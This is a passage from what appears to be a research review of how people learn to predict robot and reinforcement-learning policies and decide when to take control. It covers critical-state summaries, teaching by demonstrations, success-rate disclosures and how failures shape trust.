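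Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, published a similar method in the same year. They define the importance of a state as

I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

The two formulas can rank situations differently, as an invented example with four possible actions shows:

| Situation | Action values | Highest minus average | Highest minus lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open road | 10, 10, 9, 9 | 0.5 | 1 |
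| One action causes a crash | 10, 10, 10, −20 | 7.5 | 30 |
| Only one action avoids a crash | 10, −20, −20, −20 | 22.5 | 30 |

Both formulas give the open road a low score. But the HIGHLIGHTS formula gives the same score to a situation with one action to avoid and a situation with only one safe action, although the second is much more dangerous. Amir and Amir acknowledge that their measure is sensitive to the number of possible actions, since a state can score highly because of a terrible action that the agent would never take.

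### Deciding whether to trust a policy and when to take over

Huang and colleagues expect users to compare the policy's critical states with the ones they would pick themselves. Suppose a car's critical states include stopping for a pedestrian at a crosswalk, but none shows a pedestrian crossing elsewhere. A passenger might accept the ride but be ready to take control when someone crosses away from a crosswalk. If the critical states show the car doing something clearly wrong, the passenger can refuse to use it.

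The researchers tested how 72 people responded to such clues about a policy for Pong, a game in which two paddles hit a ball back and forth. One group saw a correct set of critical states. Other groups saw a set with one important state missing, one unimportant state added, or one wrong action. A comparison group learned only that the policy won 95% of its games. Everyone then said whether they would take control in each of six scenes, two of which were critical because the ball had almost reached the paddle.

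The wrong action sharply lowered people's trust in the policy and made them significantly more likely to take control in one scene, with a borderline result in another. A missing critical state did not significantly reduce trust, and there was only weak evidence that it made people more willing to take control. This is a problem for the method, because operators most need to step in when the policy doesn't recognise a danger, and to notice that gap they have to think of a situation nobody has shown them. Almost half of the participants who saw only correct critical states also took control unnecessarily in a critical scene, although they had watched the policy handle similar ones. However, with about a dozen people in each group, the experiment could detect only large effects.

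The researchers then used two real neural-network policies for driving on a simulated highway. One had trained for 10,000 rounds and crashed about once every 700 time steps. The other had trained for 3,000 rounds and crashed only slightly more often, about once every 640 steps, but it failed in some simple traffic scenes that the first could handle. The researchers recorded 10,000 time steps of each policy, sorted the most critical 10% into ten groups of similar states, and chose the most critical state from each group. Sixty people saw either these ten states, ten random ones or a one-minute video, then rated how likely they would be to take control in nine new scenes.

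People who saw the critical states were significantly more willing to take control from the worse policy than from the better one, while the other two groups showed no such difference. Ten well-chosen scenes therefore revealed a weakness that a minute of ordinary driving did not, even though the two policies had similar crash rates.

Still, this result shows only which policy people trusted less. The main analysis combined the answers for all seven critical scenes, so it doesn't show that people identified the scenes where the worse policy would fail. Participants could also compare the two policies, while an operator usually has only one. People who saw critical states were less willing than the others to take control from either policy, which is an improvement only in scenes the policy can handle.

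Amir and Amir tested their summaries on agents that play a version of Pac-Man, a game in which the player eats pellets in a maze while ghosts chase it. Each summary had five clips of 40 time steps. In the HIGHLIGHTS clips, the important moment came about three-quarters of the way through. In two experiments, 40 and 48 people compared summaries of two agents and chose one to play for them. They earned a bonus for picking the better player. In the first experiment, their odds of choosing correctly were about 2.4 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with random clips, and 12 times as high as with clips from the start of the game. The opening clips were particularly misleading because the best agent appeared to take risks early on. A variant of HIGHLIGHTS that avoided similar scenes made it easier to distinguish the two agents closest in skill.

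People's confidence did not always match their accuracy. In one comparison, they chose better with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips but were no more confident. Amir and Amir suggest that viewers may think a short summary is enough because they don't know what it leaves out.

Both methods are still influential. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists critical states as one way to summarise a policy, and *From Actions to Words* (2025) uses HIGHLIGHTS as a baseline for written summaries.

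Both formulas rely on the policy's own values, which may be wrong. If only one of four actions avoids a crash, but the policy wrongly assigns high values to all four, neither formula will select that scene. The policies that most need supervision may therefore produce the least useful summaries. Amir and Amir note that weak agents may miss situations that people would consider important, and suggest combining assessments from several agents.

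The examples also come from situations the policy has already encountered. Frost, Watkins and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories*, illustrate this with an agent that always starts in the top-left room of a small maze. It takes nearly the same path to its goal every time, so even the most important clips never show what it would do in the top-right room. The researchers used a second policy to lead the agent into unfamiliar parts of the maze, then recorded how it behaved from there.

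Participants saw ten of these clips, ten random clips from the usual starting room, or clips containing the ten most critical states. They then did two tasks about an agent starting in a new room, where it performed poorly: recognising how it would continue and predicting whether it would reach its goal. The first kind of clip led to better scores than the other two on only one of these tasks.

### What one demonstration rules out

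A different line of research teaches people the trade-offs behind a robot's behaviour. It assumes that people do something like inverse reinforcement learning, which means inferring the rewards that would explain an agent's actions. For instance, if a robot walks around a puddle, people conclude that it avoids getting wet.

Lee, Admoni and Simmons (2022), in *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe the method with a delivery robot on a small grid, much like the taxi robot. Its total reward is a weighted sum:

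R = w_m × (mud patches crossed) + w_r × (recharges) + w_a × (actions taken)

The weights are in the ratio −3 to 3.5 to −1, so a patch of mud carries the same penalty as three actions. People know which features matter but not their weights.

A demonstration gives information about the weights because the robot always takes the route with the highest reward. Any other route must therefore be no better than the one it took:

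w · (μ_shown − μ_other) ≥ 0

Here w is the list of weights, and each μ lists how often the features occur along a route. Suppose the robot takes two extra steps to avoid a patch of mud:

| | Mud patches | Recharges | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detour (shown) | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Straight through the mud | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Difference | −1 | 0 | +2 |

If we ignore the discount on later rewards, the rule gives −w_m + 2w_a ≥ 0, or w_m ≤ 2w_a. If an action loses the robot 1 point, crossing the mud must lose it at least 2. Researchers call this a half-space constraint because it rules out half of the possible combinations of weights.

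The learner now knows that mud carries a penalty but can't yet put an upper limit on it. The next demonstration could show the robot driving through a patch of mud when avoiding it would take four extra steps. That gives w_m ≥ 4w_a, so the penalty for mud is at most 4 points. On a grid, a detour always adds an even number of steps. Someone who has drawn both conclusions can therefore predict the robot's choice between one patch of mud and any detour, without knowing that the exact penalty is 3.

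A demonstration's behaviour equivalence class is the set of all weights that would make the demonstrated route the best one. These are the weights that remain possible after the demonstration. A smaller class makes a demonstration more informative, at least for a learner who considers the right alternatives.

The standard method compares the robot's route with routes that differ at first by a single action, but people may consider other alternatives. Someone who has just learned that the robot is penalized for crossing mud will more likely imagine it going all the way around. Lee and colleagues therefore simulate what learners might expect at each stage, and choose the demonstration that would change the learners' beliefs the most. Choudhury, Miura and Zilberstein (2025), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning Approach for Policy Summarization*, also choose demonstrations based on what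 the user already believes about the agent's rewards.

Lee and colleagues taught 216 people the policies of three robots, using five to seven demonstrations for each. Abstract shapes replaced mud and other objects, so people couldn't rely on what they already knew about them. Participants then predicted each robot's whole route on six new maps. They were right on 86% of the easy maps, 71% of the medium ones and 40% of the hard ones.

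Choosing demonstrations to surprise the learner made no significant difference overall. It raised accuracy on hard maps from 37% to 44% but lowered it on easy maps from 90% to 83%, and people found the learning more demanding. In theory, all the sets of demonstrations narrowed the possible weights equally, so the difference must lie in what people learned from them. The researchers suspect that the first few examples may have been too surprising to follow.

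### Adding tests and feedback

A fixed set of demonstrations can't adjust to a learner who has misunderstood one. Lee, Simmons and Admoni (2024), in *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency*, therefore added tests along the way. Their teaching loop has four steps:

1. The learner watches a few demonstrations about one trade-off, such as mud against extra steps.
2. The learner predicts the robot's route on a new map.
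3. If the prediction is wrong, the software shows the correct route beside the learner's and gives another demonstration aimed at the mistake.
4. The learner takes another test on the same point. If that goes wrong too, the software continues with tests and feedback until the learner gets it right.

To choose each demonstration, the software uses a particle filter, which keeps a large collection of guesses about what the learner believes. Each guess is one combination of weights. After a demonstration, the software gives less importance to guesses that conflict with the robot's route. It also uses wrong answers as evidence. A learner who sends the robot through mud to save two steps probably thinks the penalty for mud is smaller than the penalty for two steps, so the software shifts its guesses in that direction.

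The researchers compared the full loop with demonstrations alone and with a partial version that had tests and feedback but no extra lessons after mistakes. They measured regret, the difference in reward between the robot's best route and the route the learner predicted. They analyzed data from 204 of the 206 people, 68 in each group.

Average regret was 0.42 with demonstrations alone, 0.29 with the partial loop and 0.24 with the full loop. The 43% reduction between demonstrations alone and the full loop was statistically significant, but the partial loop did not differ significantly from either of the others. Each group saw the same median number of demonstrations and tests, so the full loop's advantage probably came from matching the lessons to the learner. The advantage was larger with the harder of the two robots, where average regret fell from 0.62 to 0.33.

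Learners did not notice the benefit. The three groups gave similar ratings of how well they understood the robot.

Regret measures how well people have learned the robot's trade-offs, but it is a weaker measure of whether they know where the robot will go next, which is closer to what an operator cares about. If two routes earn almost the same reward, a person who predicts the wrong one has very little regret, even though someone standing beside the robot may be in its way on one route and safe on the other.

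### Correcting a robot's mistakes

All these lessons show a robot behaving correctly. Mathematics students who explain and correct wrong answers often remember more later, and *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* tests whether this approach also works for teaching people robot policies. Rithika Narayan completed the study as a thesis in May 2025 and posted it online in August 2026.

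Narayan taught 39 people the policies of two robots, the taxi and one that could pick up a skateboard to make its later moves easier. Everyone saw the same demonstrations and got feedback on wrong answers, as in the partial loop of the 2024 experiment, but the practice tests differed between three groups. The control group predicted the robot's route. A self-explanation group also wrote down their reasoning. The third group saw a wrong route, explained what was wrong with it, and then gave and explained the correct one. Narayan took these wrong routes from the most common mistakes in the earlier experiment, such as driving through mud when a short detour would have been better.

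Participants took a test straight after the lessons and another 24 to 36 hours later.

| | Control | Self-explanation | Wrong examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| People at the first test | 14 | 13 | 12 |
| People at the delayed test | 12 | 8 | 10 |
| Change in average number of correct routes | Fell | Rose | Rose |

Average regret rose in the control group and fell most in the self-explanation group. Narayan takes these trends as a sign that explaining and correcting mistakes helps people remember a policy. But none of the differences between the groups was statistically significant, whether in test scores, changes between tests, or ratings of the lessons and the effort involved. With only eight people left in the self-explanation group, one or two unusual learners could have produced its improvement. Narayan estimates that a conclusive experiment would need at least 20 people in each group, and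 perhaps 40.

The clearest result was that people predicted the taxi significantly better than the skateboard robot on the first test, by both measures. A day later, only the difference in regret was still significant.

Two coders sorted 363 of the written explanations into types and agreed on 78% of those both had read. Of the 25 people who wrote explanations, 15 mostly discussed drawbacks and trade-offs. One of them wrote that fetching a recharge would lengthen the trip too much to be worthwhile. Four mainly restated the task, three described how confident or confused they felt, two copied earlier demonstrations, and one fitted none of these types.

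People who reasoned about trade-offs generally made better predictions than the others, as the theory behind the lessons assumes. However, the groups were very small, and cause and effect may be reversed. People who already understand a robot's trade-offs will naturally mention them when explaining an answer, and the rest may have little to cite except the instructions.

### Why complicated policies stay hard to predict

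Narayan writes that people's understanding of complicated policies seems to hit a ceiling, even after several improvements in teaching. In the 2022 experiment, people predicted fewer than half of the hard routes correctly with either method of choosing demonstrations. Two years later, the full teaching loop helped most with the skateboard robot, but that robot was still harder to predict than the delivery robot.

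The skateboard makes the robot's route harder to predict. Suppose the robot loses 1 point for each action on foot and half a point for each action on the board, and fetching the board takes three extra actions. The detour is worthwhile only if the robot then rides more than six squares. To predict its route, a person has to consider the distance to the board, the distance from there to the destination, and both penalties, whereas with mud a single comparison is often enough.

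Some people may therefore have made mistakes because they miscalculated the route. The lessons are based on the assumption that people who have learned the weights can work out the best route, but a person might know the weights well and still choose the wrong path on a crowded map. The test scores don't show whether a mistake came from not knowing the weights or from miscalculating the route. More demonstrations would help only with the first kind of mistake. For the second, a display of the robot's planned route would help the operator more.

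Another option is to make the robot itself easier to predict. In *Generating Plans that Predict Themselves*, Fisac, Liu and colleagues (2018) had robots choose routes whose first steps made the rest easy to guess, even when a shorter route existed. People then predicted the remaining steps significantly better.

### When a robot departs from its intended behaviour

The delivery robot never fails, because it always takes the best route for its rewards. A learner who predicts it wrongly has misjudged a trade-off. An operator beside a robot arm needs to know when a trained network will do something its designers did not intend, such as closing the gripper just short of a bowl. The lessons about mud and skateboards don't cover this kind of error. A robot arm that learned by copying people also may have no reward weights to teach.

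The same reasoning could mislead an operator when a robot makes a mistake. Suppose the delivery robot's camera misses a patch of mud, and the robot drives through it although a two-step detour was available. An operator who treats every route as the robot's best choice will conclude that driving through mud is no worse than a two-step detour. They will then make worse predictions when the camera is working, and they still won't know that it can miss mud.

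Critical states are more useful here because they come from the trained policy and can show it choosing a wrong action. But they reveal only errors that occur in the recorded situations and that the policy's own values mark as important. If a policy fails mainly when someone moves the camera, as many did in tests by Fei and colleagues, clips recorded with the camera in its usual place will not show those failures.

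The study closest to a takeover decision is Menkes, Hallak and Amir's *"Trust me on this" Explaining Agent Behavior to a Human Terminator* (2025). The operator in their study can take control from an agent for a fixed number of steps, with a fixed penalty each time. A takeover is worthwhile only if it improves the outcome by more than the penalty, so the operator has to know where the agent performs badly.

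For their experiment, the researchers planted a flaw in a simulated car on a four-lane highway. The car drove well in three lanes, but in the leftmost lane it repeated a single action, either speeding up or slowing down. Software chose five recorded drives to show to each participant. It scored each possible set of drives by training a simple program to imitate the car from those drives alone, and then testing the program on other drives:

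score = average of log P(a | s)

P(a | s) is the probability the program gave to a, the action the car took in situation s. If it gave two such actions probabilities of 0.8 and 0.5, the score would be about −0.46, and perfect predictions would score 0. The software works without being told where the flaw is, which is an advantage over teaching methods that start from a known weakness.

The 160 participants saw either a high-scoring or a low-scoring set of drives. They then chose the scene where they would take control from each of ten pairs of paused scenes. Five of the pairs had a right answer, the scene in which the car was about to drive badly. People who had seen the high-scoring set chose significantly better (p = 0.02) and were more likely to recognise that the car needed help in the left lane.

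So a few well-chosen examples can help people decide where to take over from a flawed agent. However, the study compared good examples with poor ones and had no group that saw none, so the benefit over no preparation is unknown. The flaw was also very simple, with a visible lane marking as its boundary, much like the rules that players learned in the assembly-line game. Preliminary tests by Menkes and colleagues suggest that people can focus on the wrong feature when a policy's behaviour is more varied. Participants who saw a summary with collisions tended to match it to other scenes with collisions, regardless of how fast the car drove or how it changed lanes.

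Choosing between two scenes was also easier than deciding whether to take over from a real robot. Each scored pair contained one scene in which the car needed help, so participants never had to decide whether to step in at all, and guessing would have been right half the time. An operator whose robot fails once in 20 runs has to decide on every run, while the robot is moving and with no second scene for comparison.

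## Predicting whether a robot arm will complete a household task

Participants in the highway experiment had watched the car drive before they chose where to take over, but someone who gives a household robot a new chore may have only a test result to go on, such as four successes in five attempts. Sheidlower and colleagues tested how non-experts interpret such results. They used recordings of learned policies attempting real tasks, so the failures were not staged.

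### Judging a robot from its test results

The researchers recruited 112 people online and excluded 11 who did not finish or repeatedly failed checks that they had read the information. The other 101 each considered 16 tasks, such as closing an oven door or stacking two cups, taken from published evaluations of three policies.

For each task, participants saw the request, a photograph of the robot before it started, and up to four kinds of information:

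| Kind of information | Example for moving a bottle of tea to the refrigerator door |
|---|---|
| Estimated success rate | One success in five attempts |
| Estimated failure | Trying to pick up something other than the tea |
| Success rate on a similar task | Four successes in five attempts at moving a can of soup |
| Failure on a similar task | Grasping the can but then halting |

Every participant saw all 16 combinations of the four kinds of information, including none, matched with the tasks at random. They rated statements about the robot on a five-point scale, including one that they were confident it would succeed. Then they watched a video of an attempt. The chance that the video showed a success equaled the task's true success rate.

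The "estimates" were the robot's actual results on that task, which the researchers presented as its own forecasts, so they were as accurate as possible. In practice, a robot would have to calculate its chance of success, for example from its first camera image, as *VLAConf* (2026) proposes, and its estimates would be less reliable.

People understood what the rates meant. The higher the estimated rate, the more comfortable they were with the idea of the robot doing the task in their home. The rates accounted for about a quarter of the variation in their answers.

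### How good is 61.9%?

Sheidlower and colleagues inferred yes-or-no predictions from the confidence ratings because they did not ask participants for them directly. They counted participants as predicting success if they agreed or strongly agreed that they were confident, and as predicting failure if they gave any other answer, including a neutral one. By this measure, only the estimated success rate significantly improved people's predictions, and those who saw it were right 61.9% of the time.

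The 16 success rates average 65.9%, so someone who predicted success every time could expect a better score than that. A person who used the estimates well would do better still. The robot succeeded less than half the time on only four tasks: stacking the cups and moving a carrot, at 40%, and pushing down a toaster lever and moving the tea, at 20%. Predicting failure on those four and success on the rest gives an expected score of

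(1/16) Σ max(pᵢ, 1 − pᵢ) = 75.9%

where pᵢ is the success rate for task i. Nobody could expect to beat this from the rates alone, because chance decided which video each person saw.

However, the scoring probably made people look worse at prediction than they were, because the researchers counted "neutral" as a prediction of failure. Someone who gave the robot a 60% chance of success might have chosen "neutral" because they weren't confident. Someone who answered "neutral" to every question would have scored about 34% without predicting anything. So the 61.9% doesn't show that people would do worse than always predicting success if they had to choose between success and failure.

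The scoring may also have exaggerated how much the estimates helped. People with no information have good reason to stay neutral, and seeing a rate of 80% gives them a reason to commit to a prediction. Their score would then rise even if they had expected success all along. Paying people for yes-or-no predictions, as Anthis and colleagues did with the diagram tool, would distinguish better predictions from greater willingness to answer.

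Even someone who made the best possible use of the rates would miss many failures, because the rates don't show which attempts at a task will fail. If the robots attempted each of the 16 tasks once, they would fail between five and six times on average. Predicting failure on the four tasks with the highest failure rates would catch only about half of these. The rest would occur on tasks that usually go well, such as lifting the lid off a pan, where the robot failed once in five attempts.

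When participants were most confident that a robot would succeed, its average success rate was only about 76%. The researchers suggest that people may be miscalibrated, but this is hard to establish because strongly agreeing that a robot will succeed doesn't correspond to a particular probability. Still, an operator who feels this sure should expect about one in four attempts to fail.

### Why similar tasks were a poor guide

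At the end, 84% of participants agreed that the success rate on a similar task was useful, the highest figure for any of the four kinds of information. Yet it did not significantly improve their predictions. The list of tasks suggests why. Three members of the researchers' laboratory had chosen the most similar task for each one, based on the skills the robot needed, but the success rates often differed widely:

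| Task | Success rate | Similar task | Its success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move a can of soup to the refrigerator | 80% | Move a bottle of tea to the refrigerator door | 20% |
| Close the oven door | 80% | Push down the toaster lever | 20% |
| Wipe the cutting board | 100% | Push down the toaster lever | 20% |
| Move the salt shaker onto a plate | 75% | Put a carrot on a plate | 40% |
| Move a banana from the sink to the stove | 80% | Move a banana from the stove to the sink | 80% |

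A person who predicted success whenever the similar task had a success rate above 50%, and failure otherwise, would be right only 49.1% of the time on average. This is partly because nine of the 16 pairs combined results from different policies. But the same policy attempted both the soup and the tea, and a reasonable person would expect a robot that can put away one to put away the other too. Soh and colleagues found that people do extend their trust in a robot to similar tasks.

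Nineteen participants were wary of the comparison, saying that its value depended on how similar the two tasks were. One of them would ignore it and rely on instinct if the tasks weren't alike.

The rates are also uncertain, since 11 of the 16 each came from only five attempts. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2024) recommends that researchers report the number of attempts and the uncertainty along with the percentage. Its example starts by treating every possible success rate as equally likely, then updates on the results. By that method, four successes in five attempts give a 95% range of about 36% to 96% for the true rate. This uncertainty didn't affect Sheidlower's participants, because the researchers used the observed rates to choose the videos, but it would matter to an owner deciding whether to let the robot handle a vase unsupervised.

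### What a single rate hides

A success rate also averages over conditions that an operator could see in advance. Kress-Gazit and colleagues tested two shirt-folding policies, running each five times from each of five starting arrangements. The policies succeeded in 72% and 80% of runs, but both always succeeded from three of the arrangements and mostly failed from a fourth.

For the first policy, predicting failure on the two hardest arrangements and success on the others would have caught all seven failures, with three false alarms. Those predictions would have been 88% correct, compared with 72% for always predicting success. The 88% is inflated because the rule was derived from the same runs used to test it, but it shows how much better predictions could be if the operator knew which arrangements were difficult.

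Such knowledge can also go out of date. The first policy had succeeded in 13 of 20 runs from four of the arrangements. After someone reorganised the laboratory, the researchers ran it eight more times from those four, and it failed every time. They suspected a change in the surroundings, but an operator who knew only the earlier success rate would have had no reason to expect the failures.

Measuring success at each step of a task shows an operator when to pay attention. One of the researchers' pancake policies served the pancake in only four of 23 runs. It picked up both spatulas and flipped the pancake every time, but lifted it afterward in only five runs. An operator who knew this could relax until the robot had flipped the pancake, then watch closely as it tried to lift it.

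### What failure descriptions add

In the online study, descriptions of failures did not make people more comfortable with the robot or significantly better at predicting success. They did make people feel better informed, although less so than the success rates did. The estimated failure was rated useful by 63% of participants, and the failure on a similar task by 71%.

It would be surprising if the failure descriptions had improved those predictions much, because someone who reads that a robot may drop a can learns what a failure would look like but not how often to expect one. The descriptions should be more useful for helping people prepare. They report that one robot pushed a pot towards the edge of the stove and another let a lid fall back onto its pan, and someone nearby could guard against both. There was nothing to guard against when the robot failed to push down the toaster lever.

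Sheidlower and colleagues did not test whether people could predict how the robot would fail or respond faster when it did, so this benefit is plausible but unproven. Each description also covered only the most likely failure. An owner who has prepared for the robot to miss the vase may be less ready for it to drop the vase, even if a drop would be more expensive. The researchers recommend reporting both common and worst-case failures.

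An example from Kress-Gazit and colleagues shows why descriptions of how a policy fails matter even when success rates are available. Two policies had to put an energy bar on a tray. The first succeeded in 13 of 20 runs and the second in 14, a difference too small to show which was better. The first failed mainly by missing or dropping the bar. The second picked it up in all 20 runs, but then sometimes moved away from the tray or put the bar somewhere else. An operator should therefore watch the first policy's grasp and the second policy's placement.

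Sheidlower and colleagues also asked 14 people in the university lobby, where the robot was shelving soup cans, about the four kinds of information. These people watched repeated attempts but did not predict the outcomes. A large majority found each kind useful, with no significant differences between the kinds. Their concerns about failure were more personal than those of the online participants. One worried about a can landing on a ceramic tile floor, and another wanted to know whether a failure would damage anything or hurt anyone. This part of the research shows what bystanders want to know, but it included few people and no predictions, so it does not show how much the information would improve their foresight.

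### Betting on a robot after it fails

Owners will also learn from watching their robots. Violette, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability*, studied how one failure affects what people expect from the next attempt. They used three categories from the study of human error:

- A slip is a physical failure to carry out the right plan, such as pushing a bottle instead of grasping it.
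- A lapse happens when the robot starts with the right plan but loses it, for example by freezing above the bottle.
- A mistake is the successful execution of a wrong plan, such as picking up a different object.

The 326 participants watched videos of a robot arm that was supposed to put a disposable plastic water bottle in the trash. Before each video, they bet $2 of their $10 payment on either the robot or a coin toss. They lost the $2 if they bet on the robot and it failed, or if they bet on the coin and lost the toss, so it made sense to bet on the robot only if they thought it had at least a 50% chance of succeeding. They also rated their confidence in the bet from 1 to 5.

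The researchers combined the two answers into a score for perceived reliability. A confidence of 4 became +4 for a bet on the robot and −4 for a bet on the coin. They compared each person's scores before and after the first video, which showed one of 11 scenarios. About 30 people saw each scenario.

| What the robot did | Type of failure | Average change after the failure | Average change if the robot then succeeded in the same video |
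|---|---|---|---|
| Pushed the bottle instead of grasping it | Slip | −3.40 | +0.23 |
| Froze for 15 seconds | Lapse | −2.46 | +1.60 |
| Put a marker in a mug | Mistake | −1.68 | +1.13 |
| Put a stapler in the trash | Mistake | −0.67 | +0.61 |
| Put a reusable thermos in the trash | Mistake | +0.19 | +1.93 |
| Put the bottle in the trash at the first attempt | None | | +1.31 |

A person who switches from the robot to the coin, with a confidence of 3 both times, moves by 6 points. The average fall after a slip is therefore about what we would see if half the group made that switch and the rest didn't change.

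The researchers describe the evidence for a difference between the five failures as weak. The difference was significant on its own (p = 0.034) but not after they corrected for the number of planned tests (q = 0.068). The standard errors are 0.8 to 0.9 points, so neighbouring failures in the table could easily swap places if the study were repeated. The contrast between slips and the thermos error is more convincing, partly because it fits the reasons people gave for their bets. Of the 30 people who saw the slip, 14 gave the robot's past failure as a reason to bet against it, as did 12 of the 28 who saw the lapse. Only five of 26 mentioned failure after the thermos error, and three of 30 after the stapler error.

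Earlier experiments disagree on whether the type of failure matters. Violette and colleagues cite one in which slips and mistakes had the same effect on trust when a robot approached people socially.

### Who was controlling the robot?

A person controlled the arm remotely in every video, and the researchers did not tell the participants. Remote control let the researchers stage each failure exactly, but no policy was being tested and the robot had no true success rate. The bets can therefore show how people's expectations changed, but not whether they changed by the right amount. Human control may also have made the wrong choices look more skilful than a learned policy would have.

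In *Robot Demonstration Videos Should Include Transparency Disclosures*, Nakajima (2026) tested whether 9,341 people in six countries could tell if a robot in a video was under remote control. They probably couldn't, since those who received no explanatory text judged correctly 52.4% of the time. This group recognised remote control in 64.7% of the videos that used it, but also wrongly suspected it in 55.4% of those that didn't.

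The same people were poor at judging what the robots could do. When asked whether a robot could do a task in the real world or only in limited laboratory conditions, they answered correctly 46.1% of the time and were too optimistic 43.5% of the time. When they chose which of three tasks a robot could handle, 27.9% of their answers were correct and 35.0% were too optimistic. Nakajima emphasises the overestimates, but another 37% of answers to the second question were wrong in some other way.

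Text disclosing that a video used remote control or computer-generated images raised the share of correct answers about robots' capabilities by only 1.2 to 1.5 percentage points. The improvement was no longer detectable when people watched later videos without the text. So a demonstration video seems to be a poor basis for predicting how a robot will perform at home, even when viewers are told how the video was made.

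### Visible clumsiness and wrong goals

The bets suggest that people extrapolate more from seeing a robot move clumsily than from seeing it pursue the wrong goal. One participant who saw the robot throw away the stapler said it was clearly capable but might not pick up the right item. Violette and colleagues suggest that people give partial credit. A robot that puts the stapler in the trash has completed half the task, while one that puts a marker in a mug has got both the object and the destination wrong.

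In *Spa-Bench*, Tien-Smith, Pidden and Potamias (2026) gave three current policies instructions that required spatial understanding, such as putting the upside-down white cup in a bowl. The policies succeeded in 40.7% to 52.0% of attempts when the combination of object and description was missing from their training. On a matched set of scenes, success rose by 28 to 40 percentage points when the instruction named the target directly. The policies could often make the required movement, and a user could get them to do so by changing the instruction.

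But the people in the betting experiment had to predict another attempt at the same request. A robot that has just mistaken a thermos for a bottle could easily do it again. The policies in the tests by Fei and colleagues, for example, tended to fetch the soup even when the instruction named the tomato sauce. A missed grasp, by contrast, may result from a small position error that doesn't recur. Without figures on how often each kind of failure repeats, we can't conclude that people should react more strongly to slips than to mistakes.

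Both kinds are common in real policies, but their proportions vary by task. *Failing Forward* (2026) classifies 424 failed attempts at a stacking task. The robot failed to grasp the object in 63.0% of them, attempted no action in 22.6% and handled the wrong object in 5.2%. *How VLAs (Really) Work In Open-World Environments* (2026) also found that failed grasps were the most common problem in the simulated household tasks it examined.

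Policies fail very differently when the difficult part is choosing the object. In tests by Tien-Smith and colleagues, the policies failed 77 times on new combinations that described an object's state, such as "upside-down", and in 75 of those failures they picked the wrong one of two similar objects. When they had to leave a certain number of objects in the bowl, they failed all 150 attempts, almost always by doing nothing. An owner who had watched only the first kind of task would expect the robot to pick the wrong object and might not expect it to freeze.

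### How quickly successes restore confidence

After the first video, everyone in the betting experiment watched two more in which the robot put the bottle in the trash. By the end, 310 of the 326 participants (95%) were betting that the robot would succeed, with a confidence of at least 3. People who had seen only a failure in the first video still scored lower than the others, by 3.88 to 4.58, but higher than they had before seeing the robot. The scores of people who saw the robot fail and then succeed in the first video were not detectably different from those of people who saw it succeed immediately.

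Predicting success was reasonable at that point, but such high confidence is harder to justify. Someone who starts by considering every success rate equally likely should put the chance of another success at 60% after one failure and two successes, and at 80% after three successes. A robot that fails a third of the time will still succeed twice in a row 44% of the time.

One participant concluded from the two successes that the robot had resolved its earlier error. Unlike a person, who might learn from a bad attempt, a policy that is no longer training doesn't learn between runs, so it is likely to fail again if the conditions that caused the failure return. An operator who relaxes after two good runs could therefore be surprised when the same fault recurs.

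### Failures that people don't recognise

The original plan for the betting experiment included only the thermos error. Violette and colleagues added the other two mistakes after finding that 42% of people who saw the robot throw away the thermos thought it had succeeded, although the plastic bottle was still on the table.

About 11 of the 26 people misread the thermos error this way. If their scores rose as much as those of people who saw a real success, the other 15 must have lowered theirs by about 0.6 points on average, much like the group that saw the stapler. So the thermos error seems to have done no harm to the robot's reputation partly because many people missed it and partly because those who noticed it reacted mildly.

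People can judge a robot's success consistently when they follow fixed rules. For *PROVE* (2026), an experienced annotator judged simulated robot runs by such rules and could replay unclear cases. A second annotator gave the same verdict on 95.4% of 1,000 runs. Without fixed rules, even specialists can disagree. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* describes three of its researchers watching a robot pour ice into a sink, hesitate, and then tip over the cup while putting it down. Two called the run a failure, and the third called it a success.

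A user at home has no rules of this kind and may see the attempt only once. Terashima, Yano and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Service Robot Replanning via Simple Button Interaction for Improved Task Success*, gave visitors to a mock restaurant a button to press when a robot waiter made an error. Fifteen of the 50 tasks went wrong. Visitors pressed the button in eight of them, and the robot recovered each time. The other seven tasks failed without a press. Some of these visitors had noticed the problem but did not press the button, and others had missed it despite watching closely.

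Missed failures also distort what people learn from experience, because feedback can't correct a prediction if the person misjudges the outcome. Suppose a robot throws away the right bottle in 80 of 100 attempts and the thermos in the other 20. An owner who mistakes 42% of the errors for successes will count about 88 successes. Worse, they will have fewer examples to show them that the robot confuses bottles with thermoses.

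Kress-Gazit and colleagues advise researchers to write down exactly what counts as success before testing a robot. An owner could do the same on a smaller scale by checking after each run that the bottle is in the trash and the thermos is still on the table.

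## Supervisors deciding when to step in, with and without alerts

The people who bet on the robot with the water bottle had to decide before it moved. A supervisor who watches the whole run has more evidence, since a robot may hesitate or wander before it fails, but must also decide when to step in.

### When supervisors stepped in

The tunnel experiment by Jiang and colleagues compared supervisors with different amounts of experience. Of the 27 participants, 11 were novices, 11 had some background in AI or robotics but had never used the simulator, and five had substantial experience. All watched the same four recorded missions on a screen that showed a map, the robot's planned path and its camera views. In three missions, the robot eventually got stuck. In the other, it kept moving but went back down a long tunnel it had already explored instead of entering a shorter new one.

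Each mission stopped when the participant placed a waypoint. The researchers then ran the simulation forward from that moment and compared the area the robot explored with the area it explored when nobody intervened.

| Group | When they stepped in | Area explored, compared with the robot alone | Average confidence in their interventions (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | Earliest | No significant difference | 7.0 |
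| Intermediate | Closer to the planned failure | Larger | 4.2 |
| Experienced | Closer to the planned failure | Larger | 6.8 |

The two more experienced groups gave the robot time to recover on its own. One intermediate participant waited 10 to 20 seconds after the robot got stuck against a wall, because it sometimes freed itself in that time. An experienced participant thought afterwards that waiting even longer might have worked better in one mission.

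Novices were about as confident as experienced participants, although their waypoints did not detectably help and sometimes made things worse. They struggled partly because they didn't know what to do. In one mission, novices and intermediate participants sent the robot into a narrow tunnel without recognising that it would struggle there, while experienced participants steered it away from trouble.

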